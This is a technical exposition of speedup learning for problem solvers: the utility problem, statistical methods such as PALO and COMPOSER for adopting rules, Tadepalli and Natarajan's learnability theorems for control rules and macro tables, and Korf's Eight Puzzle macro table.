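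A learned shortcut can slow a solver down even when it is valid. Suppose that to prove statement 0, a program must prove statement 1, for which it must prove statement 2, and so on up to statement 50. If statement 50 is false, the program reports failure after 50 steps. Suppose it then learns a valid shortcut from any statement i directly to statement i + 2. This roughly halves the length of a successful proof. But when statement 50 is false, the program backtracks and tries every possible sequence of single and double steps, about 20 billion in all. Storing the statements that have already failed would avoid this, but would require memory and lookup time.

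Subramanian and Hunter call a computation *separable* if the program tries exactly one rule at every point and so never backtracks. A learned rule that preserves separability does no harm and may give an exponential speedup. They also give an example in which adding a single redundant rule makes an exponential search separable, and therefore fast. The interpreter described above is separable by design, since it commits to the first operator whose rule applies.

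A solver's speed also depends on where it puts a new rule. In *Incorporating Redundant Learned Rules*, Greiner and Likuski analysed shortcuts in a simpler setting with one type of query and no redundancy at the start. A shortcut need not slow such a system down if it is in the right place. However, most learning programs kept both the shortcut and the rules they had derived it from, which was never efficient. They also tried the shortcut first, which in one of Greiner and Likuski's examples was worse than having no shortcut. Finding the best arrangement is intractable in general, but Greiner and Likuski solved several special cases in roughly linear time.

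Subramanian and Feldman were more negative about recursive rules, which can apply to their own results. In *The Utility of EBL in Recursive Domain Theories*, they concluded that learning such rules from explanations isn't worthwhile without very strong assumptions about future problems.

### Should "fast" mean worst-case or average time?

Much of the other research on speedup learning was instead about whether a change would reduce the average computation needed for the problems a solver would actually be given.

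William Cohen's *Using Distribution-Free Learning Theory to Analyze Solution Path Caching Mechanisms* (1992) analysed path caching, a simple way of reducing search in which the learner stores the solutions of its training problems in a tree and the solver searches only this tree. Cohen proved that, with high probability, this reduces the number of states visited. Tadepalli and Natarajan object that the tree may be exponentially large. If solutions consist of eight stages with five alternatives each, there are 390,625 complete solutions but only 40 pieces. Path caching has to store each combination, even though a learner could store the pieces separately and combine them. Cohen's guarantee is also only that the learner finds the best solver that searches stored solutions, and that solver may still be slow.

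#### Testing each change before adopting it

PALO and COMPOSER instead start with a working solver and improve it one change at a time. In *A Statistical Approach to Solving the EBL Utility Problem*, Greiner and Jurisica note that a change can help with one set of problems and hurt with another, so its value depends on the distribution of problems. Even if the distribution is known, finding the best solver is intractable for most interesting sets of candidates. Their method, PALO, therefore searches for a *local* optimum, a solver that no single available change would improve. With probability at least 1 − δ, the solver it returns has average performance within ε of such an optimum.

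COMPOSER works as follows:

1. It solves a random training problem with its current rules.
2. For each candidate rule, it works out how much search the rule would have avoided and subtracts the time spent checking the rule. It does not yet let the rule affect the search.
3. When a rule's average saving is clearly negative, it discards the rule. When one or more are clearly positive, it adopts the best of them.
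4. After adopting a rule, it discards the statistics on all the other candidates, because their value may have changed.

The methods differ in how much evidence they demand. PALO's test is valid for any distribution of savings up to a known maximum. In the version that Gratch and DeJong tested, the average saving over n problems must exceed

λ √(2 ln(Cπ²s²/(3δ))/n),

where λ is the most that a rule could save on one problem, C is the number of candidate rules, and s is one plus the number of rules already adopted. In the STRIPS domain they used λ = 100 seconds, C = 20 and δ = 0.1. For the first rule, the threshold is then about 360/√n seconds.

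After 100 problems, a rule would have to save 36 seconds per problem to pass the test. The average problem took only 23 seconds without learning, so even a rule that eliminated all the work would have failed. A rule that saved five seconds per problem would need about 5,200 examples. In the experiments, this version of PALO adopted no rules within 100 training problems in any of the three domains.

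COMPOSER assumes that averages approximately follow a normal distribution. It needed 15 examples on average to decide whether to adopt a rule, but the assumption makes its error rate only approximate. In *An Analysis of Learning to Plan as a Search Problem* (1992), Gratch and DeJong report that four of the 43 rules COMPOSER adopted in 24 trials made the planner slower, or 9 percent, close to the 10 percent they had set.

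Both methods can get stuck because a learner that adds one rule at a time will reject two rules that each slow the solver down alone but speed it up together. COMPOSER must also solve its training problems with its own planner, so if the planner needs exponential time and never finishes, there are no savings to measure. In Tadepalli and Natarajan's framework, the teacher supplies the solutions, so the learner can start from problems it could not solve itself.

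#### Choosing among whole algorithms

A learner can also compare complete solvers on sample problems and keep the one with the best average. Suppose there are N solvers, the user stops each run after H seconds, and a solver within τ seconds of the best average is good enough. With probability at least 1 − δ, it is enough to run every solver on

m ≥ (2H²/τ²) ln(2N/δ)

random problems. For 1,000 solvers, a limit of ten seconds, τ = 1 and δ = 0.05, that is about 2,120 problems. Since N appears only inside the logarithm, log-cardinality also limits the number of examples needed to compare speeds.

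The time limit H is essential. Suppose a solver takes ten hours on one problem in a thousand. These problems add 36 seconds to its average running time, but a sample of 100 problems has a 90 percent chance of containing none of them.

Rishi Gupta and Tim Roughgarden extended this approach to infinite families of algorithms. In one of their examples, a program packs a knapsack by taking items in order of value/size^ρ, and the learner chooses ρ. Although ρ can take infinitely many values, the order of n items changes only at values where two items swap places. Each pair swaps at most once, so m sample problems can distinguish at most about mn² choices of ρ. The logarithm of this number is small, so a modest sample is enough to find a nearly optimal ρ. Maria-Florina Balcan and others have applied similar arguments to many other families of algorithms.

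#### What the two standards guarantee

A polynomial worst-case bound holds for every problem, including those the learned solver gets wrong, whatever the distribution. It limits how quickly the running time can grow with problem size, but it doesn't guarantee any speedup on the problems a user has now. For example, for every n from 2 to 58, a solver that takes n¹⁰ steps is slower than one that takes 2ⁿ steps.

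A guarantee on average running time is stated in terms of actual times, so it can reflect a useful improvement from ten seconds to five. It applies only to the distribution that supplied the sample, and a better average doesn't mean that any particular problem is solved faster. The guarantee is also relative to the available candidates, so if they all take exponential time, even a good choice among them will take exponential time.

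Tadepalli and Natarajan suggest first using a coarse analysis to find domain structure that makes a large speedup possible, and then using a detailed cost model to fine-tune the solver.

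## Learning when to apply each operator

To use the interpreter described above, a learner has to find one control rule for each operator. The rule for operator o is its *select-set* U(o), the set of states in which the solver may apply o. The operators have fixed numbers, and the solver applies the lowest-numbered operator whose select-set contains the current state.

The numbering lets simple rules express exceptions. For example, the power rule ∫ xⁿ dx → xⁿ⁺¹/(n+1) doesn't work for n = −1, where the answer is a logarithm. If a logarithm rule for x⁻¹ has a lower number, the select-set of the power rule can be "all powers of x", because the solver will use the logarithm rule on x⁻¹ before it reaches the power rule.

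The learner chooses each select-set from a fixed collection C, such as the sets that conjunctions of features can describe. Tadepalli and Natarajan's method depends on the *most specific generalization* of a group of examples, the smallest set in C that contains them all. For conjunctions, this is the set of states that share every feature value the examples have in common. The learner in the lion example generalized this way.

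### Four conditions

Let C_n be the collection C restricted to problems of size at most n. The second theorem of Tadepalli and Natarajan states that a speedup learning algorithm exists for solvers of this form if:

1. every domain in the meta-domain has such a solver that solves every solvable problem in polynomial time;
2. every set of problems has a unique most specific generalization in C_n, and a program can compute it in polynomial time;
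3. a program can check in polynomial time whether a state belongs to a select-set;
4. log₂ |C_n| is polynomial in n.

The first condition ensures that the hypothesis space contains a fast solver. The second gives the learner a quick way to generalize, the third keeps the learned solver fast, and the fourth keeps the number of examples polynomial.

The definition of learning also requires some solver in the space to match the teacher, and even simple teachers can fail this requirement. Suppose the teacher integrates by parts on ∫ x cos x dx and ∫ (sin x) x dx, but uses a higher-numbered operator on ∫ sin x cos x dx. If sets in C can describe a product only by the type of each factor, the smallest set that covers the first two integrals is "any factor times any factor", which also covers the third. No select-set in C matches this teacher, so the theorem gives no guarantee.

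The most specific generalization is unique when C is *closed under intersection*, meaning that the overlap of any two sets in C is also in C. The overlap of all the sets in C that contain the examples is then the smallest such set. Conjunctions have this property because joining two of them with *and* gives another conjunction. Conditions joined by *or* don't have it. For example, a state that contains both a product and a sine belongs to the set of states that contain a product and to the set of states that contain a sine, and neither set lies inside the other.

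The theorem grew out of Natarajan's 1987 work on learning with *one-sided error*. There, the learner is given only members of an unknown set, and the set it outputs may omit members but must never include a non-member. As Natarajan restates the result, a family of sets is learnable in this way in polynomial time if and only if its log-cardinality is polynomial, it is closed under intersection, and a polynomial-time program can find the smallest set in the family containing given examples.

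*Learning Nested Differences of Intersection-Closed Concept Classes* (Helmbold, Sloan and Warmuth, 1990) calls the method the *Closure algorithm* and credits it to Natarajan. For concepts, *Refined Error Bounds for Several Learning Algorithms* (2015) proves that the algorithm needs no more examples than the best possible learner, up to a constant factor. The proof uses the fact that the learned set only grows and always stays inside the target, so a new example can't introduce an error.

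### From solutions to select-sets

The learner works as follows:

1. It requests a sample of solved problems.
2. It replays each solution, applying the operators one at a time, and files every state it passes through under the operator that the teacher applied there.
3. It takes the most specific generalization of each operator's file as that operator's select-set.
4. It outputs the interpreter with these select-sets.

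The learned solver reproduces the teacher's solution on every training problem the teacher solved. To see why, let s be any state in a training solution and i the operator the teacher applied to it.

1. The learner filed s under operator i, so the learned select-set of operator i contains s.
2. The target solver uses the lowest-numbered operator it can. Since it chose i, the target select-sets of operators 1 to i − 1 don't contain s.
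3. The target select-set of each lower-numbered operator belongs to C and contains everything in that operator's file. The learned select-set is the smallest set that does so. It therefore lies inside the target select-set and doesn't contain s either.
4. The learned solver therefore applies operator i to s and reaches the same next state as the teacher. The same argument applies to that state, and so on to the end of the solution.

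The generalization must be the most specific one because of step 3. If the learner generalized the sum rule's file to "any integral", the solver would try the sum rule on ∫ sin x dx before the sine rule, because the sum rule has a lower number. The integral would not change, so the solver would keep applying the sum rule forever.

A learner could detect this mistake, because the teacher's use of the sine rule on ∫ sin x dx implies that the sum rule's select-set excludes that integral. But such evidence is incomplete, because when the teacher applies operator 3, the learner cannot tell whether the select-sets of operators 4 and above contain the state. The most specific generalization needs no negative examples, because it is contained in every set that could be the target.

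On new problems, errors can therefore start only when a learned select-set is still too small. The solver then either reports failure or applies a higher-numbered operator whose select-set contains the state. More examples can correct such errors but can't cause errors on problems the solver already gets right.

In Natarajan's 1989 version, an operator's true set contains every state from which the operator begins a shortest solution. The solver picks at random among the operators whose learned sets contain the current state. Since the learned sets lie inside the true ones, every step brings the solver closer to a goal, though it can get stuck. However, the family of sets must describe exactly where each operator begins a shortest solution, which may be much harder than describing how one particular teacher behaves.

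### Why longer solutions don't require more examples

There are at most |C_n| choices for each of the k select-sets, so there are at most |C_n|ᵏ solvers, and the log-cardinality is at most k log₂ |C_n|. By the general sample bound, it is enough to have

m ≥ (1/ε)(k log₂ |C_n| ln 2 + ln(1/δ))

solved examples. For the earlier solver with five conjunctions over 20 features, this is 2,258 examples when ε = δ = 0.05.

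The bound doesn't depend on the length of the solutions, so 2,258 examples are enough whether solutions have five steps or fifty. A longer solution has more places to go wrong, but it also contains more decisions to learn from. To complete fifty steps with a total error of 5 percent, a solver must keep its error to about 0.1 percent per step. With ε = 0.001, the bound for single decisions gives about 113,000 decisions, which is about the number contained in 2,258 solutions of fifty steps.

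The decisions within a solution can depend on one another because the bound treats each whole solution as a single example. The same argument works for next-token rules when the learner receives every step. Solution length still matters indirectly, through the learner's computing time and the size n.

### Learning the sum rule

For integration, Tadepalli and Natarajan describe select-sets with a *grammar*, a list of rules for building expressions. Its main categories are:

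- *Exp*, an expression: a Term, or a Term plus or minus an Exp
- *Term*: a P-term, or a P-term multiplied or divided by a Term
- *P-term*, a single factor: a constant, a variable, a Trig, a Power, an expression in brackets, a negated term or another problem
- *Trig*: the sine or cosine of a variable
- *Power*: a variable raised to a Term

A string such as ∫ Trig + Exp dx, which mixes categories with ordinary symbols, is a *sentential form*. It represents the set of all problems that filling in the categories can produce. The collection C contains the sets that these forms represent.

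Suppose the teacher solves ∫ (sin x + x²) dx with the sequence (3, 6, 5) and ∫ (cos x + sin x) dx with (3, 7, 6). In this domain, the learner files only the part of the expression to which the teacher applied the operator:

| Operator | States in its file |
|---|---|
| 3 (sum) | ∫ (sin x + x²) dx and ∫ (cos x + sin x) dx |
| 5 (power) | ∫ x² dx |
| 6 (sine) | ∫ sin x dx |
| 7 (cosine) | ∫ cos x dx |

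Three of the files contain only one distinct problem, so each of these problems is its own most specific generalization. For the sum rule, the learner compares the *parse trees* of the two integrals, which show how the grammar builds them. It starts at the top of both trees and moves down for as long as they match:

| Part of the integral | ∫ (sin x + x²) dx | ∫ (cos x + sin x) dx | Kept |
|---|---|---|---|
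| first summand | Term → P-term → Trig → sin x | Term → P-term → Trig → cos x | Trig |
| second summand | Exp → Term → P-term → Power → x² | Exp → Term → P-term → Trig → sin x | P-term |
| variable of integration | Var → x | Var → x | x |

The learned select-set is ∫ Trig + P-term dx. It covers ∫ (cos x + x⁵) dx, which the learner has never seen, but not ∫ (x² + 3x) dx, because x² is not a Trig and 3x is a product rather than a single factor. If that integral appears as a third example, the select-set becomes ∫ P-term + Term dx.

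This procedure requires an *unambiguous* grammar, one that gives each expression a single parse tree. If a grammar instead allowed an expression to be any expression plus any other, the learner could parse x + x + 1 as either (x + x) + 1 or x + (x + 1). The examples x + 1 and x + x + 1 would then have two minimal generalizations, "Exp + 1" and "x + Exp", and the learner could not tell which one lies inside the target. Tadepalli and Natarajan's grammar avoids this because a sum always consists of a Term followed by the rest.

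The log-cardinality, log₂ |C_n|, is also small. It grows at most linearly with n, because a grammar with c symbols, including categories, has at most cⁿ sentential forms of length n. This holds even if the grammar is ambiguous. Parsing with an unambiguous grammar takes O(n²) time, so the learner can generalize, and the solver can check its rules, in polynomial time. It follows that a speedup learning algorithm exists if every domain in the meta-domain has a solver with select-sets of this kind that solves all its solvable problems (Tadepalli and Natarajan's third theorem).

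### The SIMPLEX experiment

Tadepalli and Natarajan implemented the method in SIMPLEX, the integration program with 39 operators. Besides the integration rules, it had operators for differentiating and for simplifying the result. The solver worked through each expression from the inside out. The teacher used the same order, so the proof that the learner reproduces the training solutions still applied.

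Each problem was the integral of a sum of four terms: a constant times a power of x from x³ to x⁹, a multiple of x², a multiple of x, and a final term. The multipliers of x² and x and the final term were each sin x, cos x or a digit. There are about 121,000 such problems.

After every training example, SIMPLEX attempted 100 new problems from the same distribution. A solution counted as correct only if it matched the teacher's exactly, including the simplification steps. Accuracy, averaged over 50 runs, reached 99 percent within 30 examples. Since 30 examples are a tiny fraction of the possible problems, SIMPLEX could not have reached this accuracy by memorising whole solutions.

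The theoretical bound is far larger, at about 413,000 examples for ε = 0.01 and δ = 0.05. It assumes a grammar of 34 symbols and expressions of up to 30 symbols, roughly the length of these problems. The bound must hold for every distribution and every combination of 39 select-sets, whereas the experiment used one simple distribution. Tadepalli and Natarajan attribute the fast learning to the many decisions in each example. For instance, integrating x² sin x by parts leaves an integral of x cos x, which also requires integration by parts, so one problem provides two examples of when to use that operator.

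The teacher also made the task easier, because its solver was certain to be in the hypothesis space. The teacher was itself a set of control rules that the same generalization procedure had learned from 102 examples written by people, each giving a problem and the best first operator. The experiment confirms that the learner can quickly recover rules of this form, but it doesn't test whether such rules can capture the solutions of a human or a search program. The results also measure agreement with the teacher rather than time saved.

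Tadepalli and Natarajan chose a narrow family of problems because many integrals have no closed-form answer and training the teacher by hand on a larger domain would have been tedious. They state that the choice of distribution made little difference to learning, but they present a learning curve only for this family.

### Counting mistakes instead of examples

A learner can also improve while it works. It attempts each problem, sees the teacher's solution, and updates its select-sets if its own solution differs. In this *mistake-bound* version of learning, the aim is to limit the total number of mistakes on any sequence of problems, even one that an adversary chooses.

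Every mistake enlarges at least one select-set, because the first wrong decision occurs at a state that the right operator's select-set should have contained. With conjunctions over 20 features, an operator's first example sets a required value for every feature, and each later enlargement drops at least one of these requirements. So an operator can cause at most 21 mistakes, and five operators at most 105. Sentential forms also allow only polynomially many enlargements, because each enlargement removes part of a parse tree whose size is proportional to the length of the expression.

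For a learner that uses most specific generalizations, the conditions of Tadepalli and Natarajan's second theorem guarantee a polynomial mistake bound only with the further condition that a select-set can grow at most polynomially many times. Their remark that the theorem's conditions always guarantee such a bound omits this requirement. Suppose each problem is an n-bit number and C consists of the sets "all numbers up to b". The log-cardinality is only about n, and the smallest set containing the examples is easy to find. But if the problems arrive in the order 1, 2, 3 and so on, the learner makes a mistake on every number up to the true limit, which can be close to 2ⁿ.

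A learner with unlimited computing time could avoid this by giving the most common answer among all solvers still consistent with the examples seen so far. Each mistake would eliminate at least half of these solvers, so the learner would make at most log₂ |F_n| mistakes.

Presenting the examples in random order also solves the problem. Helmbold and colleagues proved that the Closure algorithm then errs on the i-th example with probability at most d/i, where d is the VC dimension. For the sets "all numbers up to b", d is 1, so the learner makes at most about 7.5 mistakes on average in the first 1,000 examples. It errs only when it sees a member of the set larger than any it has seen before, which happens less often as it sees more examples.

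*Autonomous Learning of Action Models for Planning* uses one-sided error for a related task, learning what actions do rather than when to apply them. The learner has a planner and a simulator and must find an action model after at most polynomially many faulty plans.

### Acting in an uncertain world

The method so far assumes that operators have predictable effects and that the solver sees the whole state. *Learning to Take Actions* (Khardon, 1999) drops both assumptions, so actions may have random effects and the learner observes only some measurements of the world. Each example is a *run*, a record of the teacher's observations and actions until it reaches the goal or runs out of time. Because the run already contains the observations, the learner doesn't have to replay the actions, which would be unreliable when their effects are random.

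Khardon proved that the general sample bound still holds when runs replace solved examples. If the learner finds a strategy in its hypothesis space that is consistent with as many random runs as the bound requires, then with probability at least 1 − δ the strategy's success rate is at most ε below the teacher's. If the teacher reaches its goal in 90 percent of runs and ε = 0.05, then with the same probability the learner's strategy does so in at least 85 percent. The number of runs needed does not depend on their length or on the complexity of the world.

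The new difficulty in this proof is that once the learned strategy departs from the teacher's, it may reach situations the teacher never encountered, so the training examples don't come from the distribution it will face. Khardon's solution relies on both strategies being deterministic, so that all the randomness comes from the world. Any run that both strategies could produce then has the same probability under either. With enough examples, such runs make up at least 1 − ε of the teacher's total, so the learner loses at most ε of the teacher's successes. Khardon left open whether a similar result holds for teachers that act at random or for examples with errors.

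#### Rules in a learned order

Khardon also replaced the fixed numbering of operators with a *priority list* of rules. The agent follows the first rule whose condition holds, and the same action can appear in several rules. This would accommodate the earlier example of a teacher who integrates some products by parts but not others. But each condition may contain only a fixed number of tests.

To learn such a list, the program looks for any rule that applies to at least one remaining example and gives the right action in every one it applies to. It adds this rule to the end of the list, removes the examples the rule covers, and repeats. No early choice can prevent success, because the teacher's list still fits the remaining examples.

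The rules can contain variables. In the blocks world, a standard planning problem about rearranging stacks of blocks, one rule is to move x onto y if both have nothing on top, the goal has x on y, and y is already in place. This rule works for any number of blocks. "In place" needs a recursive definition, because a block is in place only if the block below it is. Khardon's learner can construct such concepts by trying every definition of a limited form, and it can recover a small internal memory in the same way.

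Strategies that call other strategies as subroutines are harder to learn. If a subroutine keeps control until it reaches its own goal, learning is efficient when the teacher labels which actions belong to the subroutine. Without these labels, finding a strategy consistent with the examples is NP-hard, even with two actions, one subroutine that the learner already knows, and rules that test a single feature.

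#### Experiments with a planner as teacher

Khardon's *Learning Action Strategies for Planning Domains* (1997) describes experiments with L2Act, a program based on the priority-list method. In one experiment, a planner supplied solutions to blocks-world problems with eight blocks. Strategies learned from about 315 of these solutions, containing 4,800 steps in total, solved about 80 percent of new eight-block problems and about 60 percent of problems with 20 blocks, which were too large for the planner.

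The theorem covers neither result, because no strategy in the hypothesis space matched all the planner's solutions and the larger problems came from a different distribution. In the blocks world, L2Act learned despite the mismatch, but in a logistics domain the planner's solutions were too inconsistent for it to learn from. When Khardon replaced the planner with a hand-written strategy, L2Act did about as well in the logistics domain as in the blocks world, although no strategy in the hypothesis space exactly matched the hand-written one either.

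## Learning a table of stored operator sequences

In Tadepalli and Natarajan's framework, learned knowledge is either a control rule, which chooses one operator at a time, or a *macro-operator* (*macro*), a stored sequence of operators that the solver applies as a unit. Macros go back to STRIPS, an early planner that kept successful action sequences for later use, and robotics researchers still work on them. For example, *Macro-Operator Generation and Predicate Selection for TAMP Operator Learning* (2026) finds linked pairs of actions in a robot's training data and adds each pair to the planner's operators.

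A macro added to an ordinary search shortens the path to a solution, but it also adds one more alternative to try, which can cause the utility problem described earlier. *Macro-Operators* (Korf, 1985) eliminated the search by using a *macro table*, which has a column for each feature of the state and a row for each value the feature can have. At every stage, the solver looks up one cell and applies its macro.

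### A macro table for the Eight Puzzle

The Eight Puzzle has eight numbered tiles and one blank space in a three-by-three frame. Korf's goal state, written row by row with a dot for the blank, is

1 2 3 / 8 · 4 / 7 6 5

Each position has the number of the tile that belongs there, and the centre is position 0. The features are the blank and the eight tiles, and the value of a feature is its current position. The letters R, L, U and D stand for moving a tile right, left, up or down into the blank. Four columns of Korf's table are:

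| Current position | Blank | Tile 1 | Tile 2 | Tile 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | null | – | – | – |
| 1 | UL | null | – | – |
| 2 | U | RDLU | null | – |
| 3 | UR | DLURRDLU | DLUR | – |
| 4 | R | LDRURDLU | LDRU | – |
| 5 | DR | ULDRURDLDRUL | LURDLDRU | – |
| 6 | D | URDLDRUL | ULDDRU | null |
| 7 | DL | RULDDRUL | DRUULDRDLU | URDL |
| 8 | L | DRUL | RULLDDRU | RULD |

"Null" means the feature is already in place, so the solver does nothing. A dash marks a position that an earlier feature occupies.

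The solver places the blank first, then tile 1, tile 2 and so on. From the starting position 6 1 3 / 8 4 7 / 2 5 ·, it proceeds as follows:

| Feature | Found at position | Macro | Board afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| blank | 5 | DR | 6 1 3 / 8 · 4 / 2 5 7 |
| tile 1 | 2 | RDLU | 1 8 3 / 6 · 4 / 2 5 7 |
| tile 2 | 7 | DRUULDRDLU | 1 2 3 / 6 · 4 / 5 8 7 |
| tile 3 | 3 | null | unchanged |
| tile 4 | 4 | null | unchanged |
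| tile 5 | 7 | ULDRURDLLURD | 1 2 3 / 7 · 4 / 6 8 5 |
| tile 6 | 7 | URDL | 1 2 3 / 8 · 4 / 7 6 5 |

Tiles 7 and 8 must now be in place as well, because with everything else in place, swapping them would give a position that no sequence of moves can solve. The whole solution has 32 moves.

A macro may temporarily move features that were already in place. The macro for tile 2 pushes tile 1 out of its corner on the second move and brings it back only on the ninth of its ten moves. Korf observes that every published method for Rubik's Cube disturbs finished parts of the cube in this way, which makes it hard to measure progress move by move. On the 2 × 2 × 2 version of the cube, Korf tested four plausible scores, such as the number of small cubes in the right place. Positions are 8.76 moves from the goal on average, and positions with the same score were nearly always within 10 percent of that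 average, whatever the score. The positions whose scores were closest to the goal's were further from the goal than average. A macro table doesn't need such a score, because only the state at the end of each macro is guaranteed.

### Why one table solves every position

The macro RDLU moves tile 1 from position 2 to position 1 wherever tiles 2 to 8 are. If the right macro depended on the whole board, the table would need a separate entry for almost every state.

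This relies on *serial decomposability*. A domain is serially decomposable for a given order of its features if every operator's effect on a feature depends only on the values of that feature and the features before it. In the Eight Puzzle, when a tile moves right, the blank's new position depends only on its old one. Tile 4's new position depends only on the old positions of tile 4 and the blank. The same is true of every other tile, so any order that starts with the blank works.

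Korf proved that every serially decomposable problem has a macro table. Suppose that features 1 to i − 1 have their goal values and feature i has the value j:

1. Take any solvable state s of this kind. Some sequence of operators leads from s to the goal, and at its end features 1 to i all have their goal values.
2. The first operator's effect on features 1 to i depends only on those features. So does the second operator's effect on the result, and so on through the sequence.
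3. The sequence therefore brings features 1 to i to their goal values from every state that agrees with s on these features. It can go into the cell for feature i and value j.

With n features, the solver reaches the goal after n look-ups. The argument also requires a single goal state, so that each feature has one goal value. In addition, no operator may lead from a solvable state to an unsolvable one. Otherwise, a macro that works from s could put the first i features in place from another state but lead to a dead end. The Eight Puzzle has no dead ends, because the solver can undo every move.

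Korf also showed that in puzzles like these, the number of states is the product of the column sizes, counting null macros, while the size of the table is only their sum. For the Eight Puzzle, the product is 9 × 8 × 7 × 6 × 5 × 4 × 3 = 181,440 solvable positions. The sum, without the null macros, is 8 + 7 + 6 + 5 + 4 + 3 + 2 = 35 macros.

| Puzzle | Solvable positions | Non-trivial macros | Average solution from the table |
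|---|---|---|---|
| Eight Puzzle | 181,440 | 35 | 39.78 moves |
| Fifteen Puzzle | about 10¹³ | 119 | 139.40 moves |
| Rubik's Cube | about 4 × 10¹⁹ | 238 | 86.38 moves |

These solutions are longer than necessary, but not long by human standards. In an informal survey by Korf, ten people who could solve the cube needed 125 moves on average.

### The same puzzle with different features

Whether a domain is serially decomposable depends partly on how it is described. The Eight Puzzle can also be described with the nine positions as features and the tiles as their values. This description contains the same information as the one with tiles as features, but Korf points out that under it the puzzle is not serially decomposable for any order of the features.

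The operator that moves a tile right is enough to show this. Let A and B be neighbouring positions, with A on the left. If B is blank, it receives A's tile, so the effect on B depends on A, and A must come before B in the order. But the effect on A also depends on B, because A becomes blank if B is blank and otherwise may keep its tile. B must therefore also come before A, so no order works.

Chalasani, Etzioni and Mount give the same example for Rubik's Cube in *Detecting and Exploiting Decomposability in Update Graphs*. If each feature records where a particular coloured square is, the effect of every twist on a feature depends on that feature alone. This stronger property, called *total decomposability*, allows any order of the features. If each feature instead records which square is at a particular place, no order works.

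Unlike the cube, the Tower of Hanoi allows only one order. A disk can move only if no smaller disk is on its own peg or the destination peg, so an operator's effect on each disk depends on all the smaller ones. The solver therefore has to place the smallest disk first and the largest last, although people usually think of the largest disk as the first subgoal.

### Cutting a solution into macros

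Korf's program filled its tables without examples, by searching from the goal state. One search finds all the macros, and Korf showed that this search takes about as long as solving a single problem by search with the same subgoals. For Rubik's Cube, the program took less than 15 minutes on a computer of the early 1980s. But the time grows exponentially with the length of the longest macro. A learner given solved examples can avoid this search, because the teacher's solutions already contain the macros.

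The difficulty is that a solution arrives as one unbroken list of operators. The learner in the example above would receive only

DRRDLUDRUULDRDLUULDRURDLLURDURDL

and would have to work out where each macro ends. Tadepalli and Natarajan's method for this is *serial parsing*. The learner replays the solution from the starting state and takes the features in order. For feature i, it looks for the earliest state, from the last cut onwards, in which features 1 to i all have their goal values. It cuts there and stores the operators since the last cut in the cell for feature i and the value that feature i had at the last cut, unless the cell is already full.

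In the example, the blank first reaches the centre after two moves, so the learner stores DR in the blank's column at row 5. Four moves later, the blank is back in the centre and tile 1 is in its corner, so the learner stores RDLU for tile 1. For tile 2, the blank returns to the centre after six moves, but tile 1 is out of place then, so the learner keeps reading. After ten moves, the blank, tile 1 and tile 2 are all in place, and the learner stores DRUULDRDLU. Tiles 3 and 4 are already in place, so their macros are null. Continuing this way, the learner gets five non-trivial macros from one solution.

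A macro in the table works whenever the earlier features are in place and the next feature has the value of the macro's row. The learner therefore never has to analyse the operators to find the macro's *preconditions*, the conditions under which it works. Explanation-based learners of the 1980s did this analysis, but Tadepalli had already found in 1991 that macros can speed up problem solving without it.

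#### Why the cuts have to be early

No macro in the teacher's table may begin with a shorter sequence that already achieves the macro's goal. If the teacher's macro for a blank at position 5 were DRRL, where the last two moves cancel out, the parser would cut after DR and put RL at the front of the next macro, storing RLRDLU for tile 1 at position 2. On a later problem that starts with the blank in the centre and tile 1 at position 2, the learned solver would begin with RLRDLU, while the teacher would begin with RDLU. Both sequences work, but the difference is an error under the definition of learning.

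Tadepalli and Natarajan therefore consider only *nonredundant* tables. A macro is nonredundant if no shorter initial part of it would work in the same cell. Any macro table can be made nonredundant by replacing each macro with its shortest initial part that works in that cell.

### The theorem and its proof

Let n now be the number of features and v the number of values a feature can have. Tadepalli and Natarajan's fourth theorem covers domains that are serially decomposable for a known order of features, with v at most polynomial in n. If the hypothesis space consists of all solvers with nonredundant macro tables in that order, serial parsing is a speedup learning algorithm when the number of examples m satisfies

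m ≥ (1/ε)(nv ln 2 + ln(1/δ)).

The proof first shows that the learner copies the teacher's macros exactly, then counts the tables it could produce:

1. **The first cut that could go wrong.** Suppose the parser has cut correctly for features 1 to i − 1, and the teacher's next macro is M. At the end of M, features 1 to i have their goal values, so the parser cuts there or earlier.
2. **It can't cut earlier.** If it did, an initial part of M would bring features 1 to i to their goal values from this state. By serial decomposability, it would do so from every state with the same values of these features. M would then be redundant, which contradicts the assumption.
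3. **Consistency.** Every stored macro is therefore identical to the teacher's. The table contains every macro used in the training solutions, so the learned solver reproduces all of them.
4. **Counting.** The learned table can differ from the teacher's only by having empty cells. There are nv cells and each is either filled or empty, so at most 2ⁿᵛ learned tables are possible for a given teacher.
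5. **Sample size.** By the bound for consistent solvers, with 2ⁿᵛ in place of |F_n|, the examples are sufficient.

Both programs are fast. If the longest macro has l operators and each operator takes time at most t, the solver runs in time at most proportional to nlt. The parser runs in time at most proportional to mrnt, where r is the length of the longest training solution.

Unusually, the count in step 4 is not the size of the hypothesis space, which can be infinite. For example, when tile 1 is at position 2, the macros RDLU, RLRDLU, RLRLRDLU and so on are all nonredundant, because tile 1 is not in place until the end of each. A bound based on the number of possible tables would then give no information.

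The smaller count is valid because the general proof only needs to cover solvers that the learner might output. Once the teacher has chosen a table, the parser can output only that table with some cells missing. The argument works without giving the learner a list of these 2ⁿᵛ tables, as long as the teacher's choice fixes them before the learner receives any examples.

The reduction in the bound is large even if macros have limited length. The longest macro in Korf's table for the Eight Puzzle has 14 moves, and there are about 358 million sequences of up to 14 moves. Counting every way to fill 35 cells with such sequences gives a bound of about 6,900 examples for ε = δ = 0.1, compared with 266 when the count is 2³⁵. The smaller bound doesn't depend on the length of the macros, so it also covers the Tower of Hanoi, where the macro for the i-th smallest disk can take 2ⁱ − 1 moves. This doesn't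 contradict the earlier result that learning requires polynomial log-cardinality, because that result applies only when solutions have limited length.

Empty cells cause a harmless kind of error, because a solver with an incomplete macro table either gives the teacher's exact solution or reaches an empty cell and can report failure. A solver whose control rules are too narrow may instead apply a wrong operator.

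### The Eight Puzzle experiment

Tadepalli and Natarajan tested macro learning on the Eight Puzzle with problems drawn uniformly from all solvable positions. After every two training examples, they tried the learned table on 100 random problems. Accuracy, averaged over 50 training sets, reached 98.7 percent after 40 examples.

The theorem asks for far more. The puzzle has nine features with nine values each, so nv = 81, and for ε = δ = 0.1 the bound is

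(81 × 0.693 + 2.303)/0.1 ≈ 585 examples.

Since only 35 of the 81 cells need a non-trivial macro, the learner can do with

(35 × 0.693 + 2.303)/0.1 ≈ 266 examples.

Even the smaller number is more than six times what the experiment used, although the experiment achieved an error of 1.3 percent, not 10.

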